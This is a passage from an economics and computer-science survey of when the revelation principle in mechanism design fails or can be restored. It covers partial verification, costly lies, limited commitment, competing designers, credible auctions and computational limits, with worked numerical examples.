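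Economists call this setting *partial verification*. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when the revelation principle holds in this setting. Strausz (2017), in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, reproduces Green and Laffont's counterexample, which has the same possible reports as the permit example.

### Why the proof fails, and when it works

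To build the truthful counterpart, the city would treat a report of 2 as a report of 3, because type 2 reports 3 in equilibrium. But type 1 can report 2, and the city would then enter a 3 for her, which she could not have reported herself under the old mechanism. This gives type 1 a new choice, whereas the standard proof relies on the counterpart giving players fewer choices than the old mechanism.

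The problem disappears if type 1 can lie either less or more. The table shows the highest average welfare in each case.

| Type 1 can report | Best mechanism of any kind | Best truthful mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 or 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 2 or 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In the first row, the city can safely grant permits for reports of 2 and 3. In the last row, type 1 can copy anything the others do, so no mechanism can deny her a permit without denying them one too. The middle row is the only one where type 1 can pass for type 2 and type 2 can pass for type 3, but type 1 cannot pass for type 3.

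Green and Laffont's *nested range condition* rules out this pattern. It requires that if type *t* can report *t*′, and type *t*′ can report *t*″, then type *t* can also report *t*″. Mathematicians call this property transitivity. When it holds, the proof works again:

1. Suppose type *t* considers reporting *t*′ in the counterpart. The designer would then send *s*(*t*′), the message that type *t*′ sends in the old equilibrium.
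2. Type *t* can report *t*′, and type *t*′ can send *s*(*t*′), so by the condition type *t* could have sent *s*(*t*′) in the old mechanism.
3. She chose *s*(*t*) there instead, so reporting *t* honestly is at least as good for her as reporting *t*′.

The condition is also necessary for the principle to hold for every goal a designer might have. Suppose type *t* can pass for *t*′, and *t*′ for *t*″, but *t* cannot pass for *t*″. The designer can offer anyone who reports *t*″ a prize that everyone wants. Type *t*′ gets the prize, but type *t* does not because it cannot report *t*″. A truthful mechanism with the same outcomes would have to award the prize for a report of *t*′, and type *t* would then report *t*′ to get it.

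Many restrictions on lying satisfy the condition. For example, a customer may be able to claim that she arrived later than she did, but not earlier. Someone who arrived at nine can claim ten, someone who arrived at ten can claim eleven, and the person who arrived at nine can also claim eleven. In *Strategy-Proof and Non-Wasteful Multi-Unit Auction via Social Network*, Kawasaki, Barrot and colleagues (2019) study a seller who relies on buyers to tell their followers about an auction. Buyers can hide followers but cannot invent them, and the revelation principle still holds. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* that the revelation principle tends to fail when people can exaggerate a little but not a lot.

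### Asking for a claim before the evidence

Strausz argues that the principle fails only because we have defined direct mechanisms too narrowly. In the permit example, the city could first ask each owner her true grade, without checking her answer, and then tell her which grade to show the inspector. An owner who claims 1 must show 1 and gets no permit. An owner who claims 2 or 3 must show 3 and gets one. A type 1 owner gains nothing by claiming 2, because she cannot show a 3. Honest claims are therefore an equilibrium, and welfare is 4/3.

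Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz (2023), in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, reach this result through Myerson's 1982 extension of the principle, in which people report in confidence and then follow recommended actions. Showing evidence is one of these actions. The city can refuse a permit to anyone who shows the wrong grade, and every type considers a refusal the worst outcome, so the city does not need the power to force owners to show a particular grade. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz show that such power can matter when no single outcome is worst for every type.

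This version of the principle has two drawbacks. Type 2 admits to having a grade 2 filter but still has to pass it off to the inspector as grade 3, so we can call the mechanism truthful only if we ignore what she shows him. The principle also gives the city little help in finding a good rule because, as Kephart (2017) observes in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, the designer must still work out which evidence each type should show.

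We cannot avoid that work by declaring 3 to be the honest report for type 2, because the right report for type 2 depends on the designer's goal. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, adapt the example so that type 3 can also report 1. If the designer wants to reward types 1 and 2 but not 3, she must reward only reports of 2, because type 3 would take any reward for reporting 1. If she wants to reward types 2 and 3 but not 1, she must reward only reports of 3.

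Ball and Kattwinkel also allow tests that people pass only with some probability. They prove that a designer who chooses the test can limit herself to mechanisms in which people state their types honestly and then try to pass. Suppose types 2 and 3 always pass for grade 3, while type 1 passes with probability *q*. If the city grants permits to those who pass, average welfare is (4 − 2*q*)/3. It falls steadily from 4/3 when the inspector always catches type 1 (*q* = 0) to 2/3 when he never does (*q* = 1).

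### When lies are possible but costly

Kephart and Conitzer ask how much it costs one type to imitate another, instead of whether it can. In one of Kephart's examples, Pam offers Beth a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten. Beth sees only how it looks, and Pam can improve its looks with dyes and scents at the following costs.

| True quality | To look fresh | To look decent | To look rotten |
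|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decent | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotten | 30 | 10 | 0 |

A sale is worth 20 to Pam, and Beth wants to buy only fresh and decent crates. If Beth buys every crate that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 to make a rotten one look decent. If Beth buys only crates that look fresh, Pam will spend 10 to make a decent crate look fresh, but she will not spend 30 to do the same for a rotten one. Beth then gets exactly the crates she wants, but only because Pam disguises the decent ones.

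Suppose the three qualities are equally likely, and a sale adds 40 to welfare if the crate is fresh or decent and subtracts 40 if it is rotten. Buying only crates that look fresh then gives an average welfare of (40 + 40 − 10)/3, or about 23.3, where the 10 is the cost of the dye.

In a truthful mechanism without payments, Beth's probability of buying a decent-looking crate can be at most 1/2 higher than her probability of buying a rotten-looking one. If the difference were larger, disguising a rotten crate as decent would gain Pam more than the 10 it costs. Decent and rotten crates together therefore add at most 40 × 1/2 = 20, and average welfare is at most (40 + 20)/3 = 20. The manipulable mechanism achieves higher average welfare even though Pam wastes money on dye.

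If Beth can charge Pam, a truthful mechanism does better still. Beth buys every crate that looks fresh or decent but charges 10 for those that look decent. Pam no longer gains by disguising a rotten crate, since the dye and the charge together cost her the full 20. She has no reason to dye a decent one, because the dye costs as much as the charge. Nobody wastes anything, and average welfare is 80/3, or about 26.7. *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart and Conitzer, 2015) gives a similar example, in which a safe driver can prove herself to an insurer by putting 10 units of effort into getting a perfect test score. Charging 6 to drivers with a merely good score keeps out risky drivers just as well, and the safe driver no longer needs to make that effort.

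Payments also solve the permit problem. The city could grant permits for reports of 2 and 3, charge 1/3 for each permit, and pay 2/3 to anyone who reports 1. Type 1 then gets 2/3 whether she is honest or reports 2, and the other types cannot report 1 to collect the money. The charges cover the payments on average, and welfare is 4/3.

But payments do not always help. Suppose Pam has to pay 15 to dispose of a rotten crate she cannot sell, so selling it is worth 35 to her, and each sale affects welfare as before. To stop her from disguising rotten crates as decent, Beth would have to charge at least 25 for decent-looking crates, and Pam would then refuse to sell the decent ones. Beth can lower the charge by randomising, but in a truthful mechanism her probability of buying a decent crate can then exceed her probability of buying a rotten one by at most 2/3. Average welfare is therefore at most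 about 22.2. If Beth instead buys only fresh-looking crates and charges 7 for them, Pam disguises decent crates but not rotten ones, and average welfare is again 23.3.

### Which costs preserve the principle

Kephart proves necessary and sufficient conditions for the revelation principle to hold regardless of the players' preferences and the designer's intended outcomes. Here *c*(*a*, *b*) is the cost to type *a* of reporting *b*, and the cost of reporting honestly is assumed to be zero.

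Without payments, the condition is that *c*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *c*(*a*, *x*) whenever type *b* can report *x*. Suppose *b* reported *x* in the old mechanism. In the truthful counterpart, type *a* can get *b*'s outcome by reporting *b*. The condition ensures that this costs her at least as much as reporting *x* did before, and she did not think *x* was worth its cost. If every lie is either free or impossible, the condition is the nested range condition. If every lie has a finite cost, the condition requires that all of a type's lies cost her the same.

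With payments, it is enough that costs satisfy the *triangle inequality*:

*c*(*a*, *x*) ≤ *c*(*a*, *b*) + *c*(*b*, *x*).

In the counterpart, the designer charges type *b* the amount *c*(*b*, *x*) that she used to spend on lying. Type *a* would have to pay both this charge and the cost of imitating *b*, so if the inequality holds, she does no better than by reporting *x* in the old mechanism. The crates violate the inequality because making a rotten crate look fresh costs 30, more than the 10 + 10 for the two smaller lies. The principle can still hold despite a violation if no chain of possible lies leads from *b* back to *a*, because the designer can then pay *a* to be honest without *b* collecting the money, as the city did with type 1.

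Whether the revelation principle survives when people dislike lying depends on how their discomfort varies with the size of the lie. If every lie troubles people equally, the principle holds even without payments. If the discomfort grows in proportion to the size of the lie, the principle holds with payments but can fail without them. If large lies are disproportionately uncomfortable, a manipulable mechanism may do better than a truthful one even with payments, because it can ask for a lie that is tolerable for types close to the one reported but too uncomfortable for others.

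Costly lies can help the designer without making the players better off. In another of Kephart's examples, a city stocks four food banks to improve its residents' diets and wants every resident to have the same utility. Its best truthful plan scores 30 on the city's measure of nutrition. A plan under which people from the western district travel to the southern food bank scores 35, but the city pays them 2 to make up for the trip, and the residents are no better off.

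### Finding a good manipulable mechanism is hard

When the revelation principle fails, the best truthful mechanism is still easy to find with a linear program, but a manipulable mechanism may be better, and finding it can be very hard.

Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the best mechanism is then NP-hard, even with one player, two outcomes and the same preferences for every type. The problem in their proof amounts to a designer trying to admit every deserving applicant and as few undeserving ones as possible. Each deserving applicant can either report honestly or show one of two documents. Every undeserving applicant can imitate any deserving applicant's honest report and also has copies of some of the documents.

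A truthful mechanism that admits the deserving applicants must accept their honest reports, which lets everyone in. A manipulable mechanism can reject those reports and accept just one document from each deserving applicant, which keeps out anyone who holds none of the accepted documents. But the designer has to choose the right combination of documents from more than a billion when there are 30 deserving applicants, and every known method needs a very long search in some cases.

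Auletta, Penna and colleagues had already proved a related result in *Alternatives to Truthfulness are Hard to Recognize*, for a designer who knows which outcome each type should get. To check whether a truthful mechanism without payments can produce those outcomes, she only has to compare each type's outcome with those of the types it can imitate. Deciding whether any mechanism can produce them is NP-hard, even with one player and two outcomes, and payments do not make it easier in general. Auletta and colleagues conclude that there is no simple description of when looking for a non-truthful mechanism is worthwhile.

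Some cases are easy. Auletta and colleagues give a fast method for problems without payments in which each type has at most one possible lie, as in the permit example. Kephart and Conitzer found that when there are no payments and every lie is either free or impossible, the problem is easy if every type should get a different outcome but hard if there are only two outcomes.

These results concern the search for a mechanism, and checking a proposed one is much simpler. With a single player, we find each type's best report, calculate average welfare after subtracting any costs of lying, and compare it with the best truthful mechanism from the linear program. That program no longer gives an upper limit on what manipulable mechanisms can achieve, but the first best still does. The city's rule of granting permits only for reports of 3 reaches the first best, so no mechanism can do better.

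## Checking whether the designer can commit and acts alone

The truthful counterpart assumes a single designer who uses the players' reports only as she promised.

### A seller who raises the price

Suppose a seller offers Ana one unit of a service in each of two periods. Ana values a unit at 3 with probability 2/3 and at 1 otherwise, and her value is the same in both periods. The seller has no costs and wants to maximize revenue. If the seller could commit to her prices in advance, she would charge 3 in both periods and earn 4 on average.

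Now suppose the seller cannot commit to the second price. If a high-value Ana always bought at 3 in the first period, the seller would take a refusal as proof of a low value and charge 1 in the second. Ana would then gain 2 by refusing. In equilibrium, a high-value Ana buys in the first period with probability 3/4. After a refusal, her value is high with probability 1/3, so the seller expects to earn 1 whether she charges 3 or 1, and she can keep the price at 3. A high-value Ana then gains nothing whether she buys or refuses, so she is willing to randomise. The seller expects to earn 1.5 in the first period and 2 in the second, or 3.5 in total.

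In the usual truthful counterpart, Ana would tell the seller her value and the seller would randomise on her behalf. But the seller would then know her value even when no sale took place. If Ana had a high value and said so, she would pay 3 in the second period, but she would pay 1 if she claimed a low value. To get her to report a high value honestly, the seller would have to sell to her for 1 in the first period, and total revenue would be only 3.

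Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) describes it as a failure of the revelation principle. The effect can discourage a seller from trying to learn anything about a buyer's demand. In the model of *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the seller typically chooses a first price that reveals nothing about it.

Ana's dishonesty raises revenue only by limiting what the seller learns, and an intermediary could do the same. Ana would report her value to the intermediary honestly, he would buy for her three-quarters of the time if her value was high, and the seller would see only whether a sale took place. Revenue would again be 3.5. Lying also doesn't raise social welfare, which is 3.5 when Ana lies and about 4.33 when she reports honestly to the seller and pays 1 in the first period.

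### One agent and a designer with limited commitment

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, proved that part of the principle holds without full commitment when there is only one agent. An equilibrium is efficient if no other equilibrium is better for one side without being worse for the other. For any efficient equilibrium of any mechanism, some direct mechanism has an equilibrium that gives every type of agent the same payoff and the designer at least as much. Reporting truthfully is optimal for the agent in this new equilibrium, but the equilibrium may require her to misreport with positive probability.

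The proof shows that the designer never needs more messages than there are types. Suppose there are two types and many messages. Each message leads the designer to some belief about the agent, and these beliefs average to the prior. Two of these beliefs, suitably weighted, also average to the prior, so the designer can drop the other messages and have the agent send the remaining two more often. Each remaining message still leads to the same belief and the same decision. The agent was already willing to send it, so the agent's payoff does not change. The designer does not lose either. If shifting weight between messages hurt the designer, shifting it the other way would help, and the original equilibrium would not have been efficient.

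An example from the same work shows why lying can help. An employer hires a worker who is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. The employer can commit to a wage but not to the speed of work, *y*, which he chooses after hearing the worker's report. Before wages, the employer gets 10*y* − *y*²/4 from a skilled worker and 10*y* − *y*² from an unskilled one. The effort costs the worker *y*²/6 if skilled and *y*²/5 if unskilled.

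Once he has promised the wage, the employer ignores the cost of effort. If he knows that the worker is skilled, he sets a speed of 20, and he must offer a wage of 67.5 to get an honest report. If unskilled workers instead claim to be skilled half the time, a claim of skill is false with probability 1/3, so the employer sets a speed of only 10, and a wage of 20 is enough.

Bester and Strausz (2003), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, return to this example and let the worker report to a device that sometimes changes the message. In the best version, the worker reports honestly and the device turns about 20 per cent of "unskilled" reports into "skilled". The table compares the possibilities, and its welfare figures include the worker's payoff.

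| Arrangement | Employer's payoff | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report to the employer | 26.25 | 26.67 |
| No report | 27.20 | 28.27 |
| Unskilled workers lie half the time | 27.50 | 29.17 |
| Honest report to the noisy device | 28.70 | 29.63 |
| Honest report, employer commits to speeds | 40.14 | 40.41 |

Lying therefore raises welfare by 2.5 compared with honest reports to the same employer. But the improvement again comes from keeping him uncertain, and the device does this while letting him pay less for a message of "skilled". Without the device, an unskilled worker will randomise only if both reports give her the same payoff. With it, she only has to break even on average, so she can lose 4 when it changes her message and gain 1 when it does not.

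With several agents, two messages for two types may not be enough. Evans and Reiche (2007), in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, give an example with two agents who each have two types. Total expected payoff reaches 13/8 if the first agent has a third message, which both of her types send half the time, and stays below 13/8 without it. The second agent reveals his type only if the designer sometimes takes actions that the designer would choose only when unsure of the first agent's type. The third message creates this uncertainty half the time, and the other two messages reveal the first agent's type the rest of the time. An intermediary who heard honest reports and replaced half of the first agent's with "unclear" would produce the same outcome.

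### Including what the designer learns

In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2018) turn this idea into a general replacement for the revelation principle. They study a designer and one agent who interact over finitely or infinitely many periods. The designer can commit to the current period's mechanism but not to later ones.

In each period, the agent privately reports her type to the mechanism. The mechanism then announces a belief, which is a probability for each type, and chooses the outcome using only that belief. Doval and Skreta prove that such mechanisms can reproduce every equilibrium outcome that the designer could get with other mechanisms. In the equilibrium that does so, the agent takes part and reports honestly, and the announced belief is the one the designer should hold.

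In Ana's case, the mechanism either announces that her value is certainly high and sells to her at 3, or announces that it is high with probability 1/3 and sells nothing. Each announcement occurs half the time, so the beliefs average to the prior of 2/3. The designer can then look for the best mechanism much as before, but with two more constraints: the beliefs must average to the prior, and the designer's actions in later periods must be best for her given her belief at the time.

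This approach can uncover better mechanisms. Earlier work studied a seller with one durable item and two periods to sell it, and found that posted prices were optimal among mechanisms in which she sees the buyer's message. Doval and Skreta show that she can earn more by rationing if she does not see the message. She sometimes withholds the item in the first period from a buyer willing to pay. Failing to sell is then weaker evidence that the buyer's value is low, so she can keep the second-period price high.

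The revelation principle assumes that the designer cannot look at the private reports. If she runs the mechanism herself and nobody can stop her from looking, the agent's lying may be the only way to keep her uncertain. A manipulable mechanism can then do better than any available truthful one.

A designer who can commit may face a different problem if she uses the same mechanism repeatedly, because the players can learn what she knows. Doval and Smolin (2026), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, consider a seller who knows whether demand is low or high, each with probability 1/2. A buyer values the item at 1/2 or 1, and the chance of the higher value is 1/3 when demand is low and 2/3 when it is high. The seller gives the item away when demand is low and charges 3/2 when it is high. Whichever value the buyer has, the expected payment equals that value, so the buyer is willing to take part once.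 The seller earns 0.75 on average, which is the item's full average value to the buyer.

If demand stays the same and the buyer returns, she knows the price after one purchase and stops buying if it is 3/2. Doval and Smolin prove that when the seller's information does not affect the buyer's own value, as here, the seller can do no better than to reveal it and use the best mechanism for each case. The seller then charges 1/2 when demand is low and 1 when it is high, and earns about 0.58. They also show that with a single buyer, the designer can always limit herself to disclosing some information and then using a truthful mechanism that depends only on the buyer's report. Repetition therefore lowers what the designer can achieve but gives her no reason to encourage lying.

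### Several designers and the same player

When several designers deal with the same player, what she wants from one may depend on what the others have offered. Her relevant information then includes those offers as well as her type, so a direct mechanism in which she reports only her type leaves some of it out.

*The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) gives an example with two designers and a player, here called Ana, who has only one type. Each designer controls one decision, which can be A, B or C. Each entry lists the payoffs of the first designer, the second designer and Ana, in that order.

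| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B | Second chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chooses A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| First chooses B | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First chooses C | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose each designer lets Ana choose between B and C. She chooses B from both, and everyone gets 1. If the second designer offered only A instead, Ana would switch to C with the first designer, and the second would get −1. Ana never chooses C in equilibrium, but because she could, neither designer deviates.

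In a direct mechanism Ana has nothing to report, so each designer fixes a decision. If the first fixed B, the second would choose A and get 2, so both choosing B is no longer an equilibrium. Unless the designers randomise, the only equilibrium is for both to choose C, and everyone gets 0. Total welfare is 3 with menus. Without them, it is 0, or about 2 if the designers randomise.

Ana does not lie in either case. The menus do better because her choice can respond to the other designer's offer. A single designer who controlled both decisions could reach a total of 14 without menus by choosing A for one decision and C for the other.

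Martimort and Stole point out that when designers compete, one may want the player to mislead another, so there may be no equilibrium in which the player is honest with all of them.

One way to restore the revelation principle is to let players also report the offers they have received from other designers. These reports could regress without end, because a rival's offer may itself depend on what players report about the first designer's offer. Epstein and Peters, in *A Revelation Principle for Competing Mechanisms*, construct a set of mechanisms large enough to contain every specific model of such competition. The revelation principle holds again with messages this rich, but Martimort and Stole note that such messages are hard to describe in practice.

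When several designers all deal with the same single player, the *delegation principle* can replace the revelation principle. Any equilibrium outcome the designers can reach by exchanging messages with her is also an equilibrium outcome when each offers her a menu of decisions, or of lotteries over decisions, and lets her choose. The menus must include options that she would choose only if a rival designer changed his offer.

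Designers who share several players may need to send messages as well as receive them. *Private disclosures* shows that a designer who first tells players something privately can protect her payoff against rivals' threats and support outcomes that standard mechanisms cannot. It establishes a new revelation principle for this case.

### An auctioneer who cheats unnoticed

A designer may also break her own rules when no player can tell. If Ana bids 0.8 and Ben bids 0.5 in a sealed second-price auction, Ana should pay 0.5. But the auctioneer can charge her 0.79 and claim that somebody else bid that much.

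Akbarpour and Li's *Credible Auctions* (2020) studies an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately. A deviation from the rules is *safe* if everything each bidder sees could also have happened under the rules for some values of the other bidders. An auction is *credible* if no safe deviation gives the auctioneer a higher expected payoff.

The first-price auction is credible for an auctioneer who wants revenue. If Ana bids 0.4 and Ben bids 0.25, the winner must pay exactly what they bid, so the auctioneer earns the most by selling to Ana for 0.4. Akbarpour and Li prove that, among revenue-maximising auctions in which each bidder acts once and only the winner pays, the first-price auction is essentially the only credible one. They assume the bidders' values are independent and come from the same regular distribution.

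This is an advantage over the second-price auction, but not over truthful mechanisms in general. In the first-price auction's truthful counterpart, Ana knows she will pay 0.4 if she reports 0.8 and wins, so the auctioneer cannot overcharge her. The first-price auction and its truthful counterpart are both credible because the winner's payment depends only on her own message. For the same reason, honesty cannot be a dominant strategy in either, because that would require the price to depend on the other bids.

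The *ascending auction*, an open format with a rising price that Vickrey compared with the second-price auction, can be credible and also make honesty a dominant strategy. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and the auctioneer starts at 1/2, the minimum price that maximises her revenue. If Ben quits at 0.6, she can sell to Ana at once for 0.6. If she instead pretended that Ben was still bidding until the price reached 0.7, Ana would stay with probability 3/4, and the expected revenue would be only 0.525.

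No direct mechanism has both properties, because the auctioneer learns every bidder's value before she sets the price. The ascending auction has both, because bidders have no reason to lie and the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone. Akbarpour and Li conclude that a designer who considers only direct mechanisms may miss the best credible mechanism.

The minimum price, however, lowers average welfare from 2/3 to 7/12, because the item stays unsold when both values are below 1/2. Without a minimum price, the ascending auction is not credible. If Ben quit at 0.3, the auctioneer could raise her expected revenue from 0.3 to about 0.36 by inventing bids up to 0.5. A first-price auction needs no minimum price to be credible, so it reaches 2/3 even when the auctioneer cares only about revenue, and so does its truthful counterpart.

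Other kinds of cheating can undermine the first-price auction too. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) study a seller whose cost is private, so bidders cannot tell which minimum price she should set. After seeing the other bids, she can quote the last bidder a different minimum price from the one her cost justifies. They prove that the revenue-maximising first-price auction is then no longer credible, but an ascending auction still can be.

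*Very Credible Auction* (2026) applies a stricter test, in which the seller may also ask for more after the bidding. The seller can infer from Ana's bid of 0.4 that her value is 0.8. If the seller then refuses to sell for less than 0.79, Ana is better off accepting than walking away, so the first-price auction fails this test.

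## Checking the limits on computation and communication

The revelation principle assumes that the designer can collect each player's full type and compute the equilibrium messages, however much communication and computation this takes. In a large problem, either task may be impossible in practice, and a manipulable mechanism that leaves the work to the players may then achieve higher welfare than any truthful mechanism the designer could run.

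### Choosing a group of strangers

*Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2004) constructs an example of this, and Conitzer gives the full proof. A designer must choose *k* people from a network in which some pairs know each other. A group is "strangers" if no two members know each other, and "linked" otherwise. Deciding whether a network contains a group of *k* strangers is *NP-complete*. Anyone can quickly check a proposed group, but no known method can quickly find such a group in every large network that has one.

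Two players, Ana and Ben, care about the choice. Ben gets 2 from any linked group and 0 from strangers. Everyone knows Ben's payoffs, so only Ana reports a type. For each possible group, she has one type that favours it, and she has one more type with no favourite. All her types are equally likely. The designer cannot use payments or randomise.

| Group chosen | Ana | Ben | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
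| Ana's favourite, linked | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Ana's favourite, strangers | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Any other group, linked | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Any other group, strangers | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the first best, the designer gives Ana her favourite group if she has one and chooses a linked group otherwise. This rule is not truthful if the network contains a group of strangers, because when Ana has no favourite, she gets 0 if she is honest and could get 1 by naming a group of strangers as her favourite.

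A truthful mechanism must remove this temptation. It can choose strangers when Ana has no favourite, which lowers welfare for that type from 2 to 1, or it can deny some type her favourite, which lowers welfare for that type from at least 4 to at most 2. Because the types are equally likely, the first option loses less expected welfare. Every optimal truthful mechanism therefore gives Ana her favourite whenever she has one and otherwise chooses a group of strangers, if there is one. To run such a mechanism, the designer must solve the NP-complete problem.

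Suppose the designer instead uses the first-best rule and lets Ana lie. The rule is easy to run, because the designer can find a linked group by taking two people who know each other and adding anyone else. If Ana has no favourite and finds a group of strangers, she names it and welfare is 1, the same as under the best truthful mechanism. If she fails to find one, welfare is 2. For all her other types, the two mechanisms choose the same group. The manipulable mechanism is therefore never worse, and it is better whenever Ana fails to find a profitable lie.

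We can calculate the averages for a network of four people in a row, each of whom knows only their neighbours. The designer must choose two of the four. Three of the six possible pairs are strangers. Ana has seven types.

| Mechanism | Average welfare |
|---|---|
| Truthful, never chooses strangers | 3.29 |
| Best truthful | 4.00 |
| Manipulable, Ana finds the lie | 4.00 |
| Manipulable, Ana misses the lie | 4.14 |

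Two strangers are easy to find in this example. In a large network, the designer's search might fail, and she might have to settle for something like the rule in the first row, which is truthful and needs no search because it rejects every group of strangers.

The truthful counterpart of the manipulable mechanism would have to find Ana's lie for her, which is the same hard problem. The designer could instead build in the same limited search that Ana would have made herself. This would reproduce the outcome, but honesty would then be best only among the strategies that Ana is able to find.

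### How far the theorem reaches

Conitzer leaves open whether the theorem extends to mechanisms with payments or randomisation. In this example, payments remove the manipulable mechanism's advantage. Suppose Ana must pay Ben 1.5 whenever the designer chooses strangers. If she has no favourite group, she would lose 0.5 by lying successfully. If her favourite group is strangers, she still gets 2.5, more than from any other report. Honesty is now optimal, the designer never has to search, and welfare reaches the first best.

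The gain is also very small on average, because it occurs for only one of Ana's types, and she has more than 500 billion billion types if the designer chooses 20 people out of 100. Making the type with no favourite much more common might not help. If the network contained only a few groups of strangers, the best truthful mechanism would then reject those groups and no longer need to search for one.

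Finally, NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that Ana will have trouble with her particular network. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, raise the same concern about other mechanisms designed to be hard to manipulate. Conitzer found that adding a first round of head-to-head contests makes several voting rules NP-hard to manipulate, but proved that, under some reasonable restrictions, a successful manipulation is usually easy to find when one exists.

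### Collecting less than a whole type

Conitzer and Sandholm also showed that a mechanism with several steps can reduce communication from an exponential amount to a linear one. In an auction of 30 items, for example, Ana may have a different value for each of more than a billion bundles, while Ben wants only one particular bundle. In a direct mechanism, Ana would have to report all her values.

Suppose Ben instead speaks first, naming his bundle and what it is worth to him. The designer then asks Ana how much less the 30 items would be worth to her without that bundle. If Ben's value is 5 and Ana's loss is 3, Ben gets the bundle and pays 3. If her loss is 6, she gets everything and pays 5. These are Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, so both do best by being honest, and the items go where they are worth most. The designer needs only a yes or no from Ben for each item and one number from each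 bidder.

Nobody lies in this auction. Ana has to report only the part of her type that matters, which avoids the burden of a direct mechanism. The auction is therefore a reason to ask questions in stages, but not to use manipulable rules.

Honesty is now slightly less secure, because it is an ex-post equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy. It is best for each player whatever values the other has, but only if the other is also honest. Ana hears Ben's bundle before she answers, so she could claim a loss of 100 if he names item 7 alone and a loss of 0 if he names items 7 and 8. No set of values would produce both answers, because giving up more items cannot reduce her loss. If she answered this way, Ben would do better to ask for both items even if he wanted only item 7. *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness* (2020) finds exponential differences in the communication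 that different kinds of truthfulness require.

The computation needed to report a type can also lower a player's payoff. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) gives the extreme example of a player whose payoff is 1 if she does no computation and 0 otherwise. She will never report her type, so no mechanism can make honest reporting an equilibrium.

A rule may need little information to choose an outcome, but a truthful mechanism may need much more to set the payments. Fadel and Segal proved that the increase is never more than exponential, but their example required only one extra bit. In *The Communication Complexity of Payment Computation*, Dobzinski and Ron (2020) found a rule for which the increase is exponential. *The Randomized Communication Complexity of Randomized Auctions* (2021) showed a similar gap for approximate Bayes-Nash truthfulness, in an auction where the buyer's values need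 only a few digits. In both cases, the procedure that needs less information works only if people answer honestly without an incentive to do so.

### When a fast algorithm replaces the best allocation

To use Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, the designer has to find the allocation with the highest total value. This is often too hard in an auction with many items, so she might use a fast algorithm to find a reasonably good allocation and calculate the payments from its results.

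Suppose there are two items. Ana values the pair at 1.2 and has no use for either item alone. Ben values the first item at 1, and Cleo values the second at 1. The designer's algorithm accepts the highest bid, then the next highest bid whose items are still available, and so on. With honest bids, Ana wins both items and welfare is 1.2, although giving them to Ben and Cleo would produce 2.

Ben can correct this by bidding 1.3. The algorithm then accepts his bid first and Cleo's second, which raises welfare to 2. The others would get a total value of 1.2 without Ben and get 1 with him, so he pays the difference of 0.2 and gains 0.8. Ana also has a reason to lie, because if everyone is honest she pays 2 for items worth 1.2 to her. She would rather bid less than 1 and lose, which also raises welfare to 2.

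This happens because the payments align each bidder's interest with total welfare. Nisan and Ronen explain that a bidder's only reason to misreport is to help the algorithm find an allocation with higher total welfare, measured by her true values and the others' reports. So if the others report honestly, a lie that benefits her also raises total welfare.

If several bidders lie at once, welfare may fall. In one of Nisan and Ronen's examples, a deliberately bad algorithm sells an item to the second-highest bidder at the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If all three bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would rather bid just below Bob, but Bob would then want to bid below Alice. Nobody has a dominant strategy, and Carol may end up with the item even though she values it least.

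Nisan and Ronen prove that fast algorithms almost always cause this problem. If an auction uses Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments with an algorithm that isn't optimal, it can be truthful only if it sometimes fails to give an item to the only bidder who wants it.

Their remedy is the *second-chance mechanism*. Each bidder reports her values and may attach an appeal, a procedure for changing the algorithm's input. Ben could report 1 honestly and ask the designer to try 1.3 as well. The designer runs the algorithm on the original reports and on each changed version, then keeps the allocation with the highest total reported value. As in a truthful counterpart, the mechanism changes Ben's report for him, but here Ben has to find the useful change. If everyone reports honestly, welfare is at least as high as the algorithm alone would achieve from those reports. Honesty is not strictly a dominant strategy,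 but a bidder who thinks a lie might help can always test it through her appeal.

### Truthful mechanisms compared with ordinary algorithms

Computer scientists have tried to measure how much welfare a designer loses by requiring truthfulness when her computing time or communication is limited. They compare the fractions of the optimal welfare that a truthful mechanism and an ordinary algorithm can guarantee. The limit is that computing time or communication may grow no faster than a fixed power of the number of items *m*.

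The answer depends on the type of values bidders have. Values are *submodular* if an extra item adds less the more a bidder already has. They are *subadditive* if a bundle is never worth more than its parts are worth separately. *XOS* values lie between these two. A bidder with XOS values has several price lists for the items, and a bundle is worth its highest total on any of those lists. A *single-minded* bidder, like Ben in the 30-item auction, wants one particular bundle.

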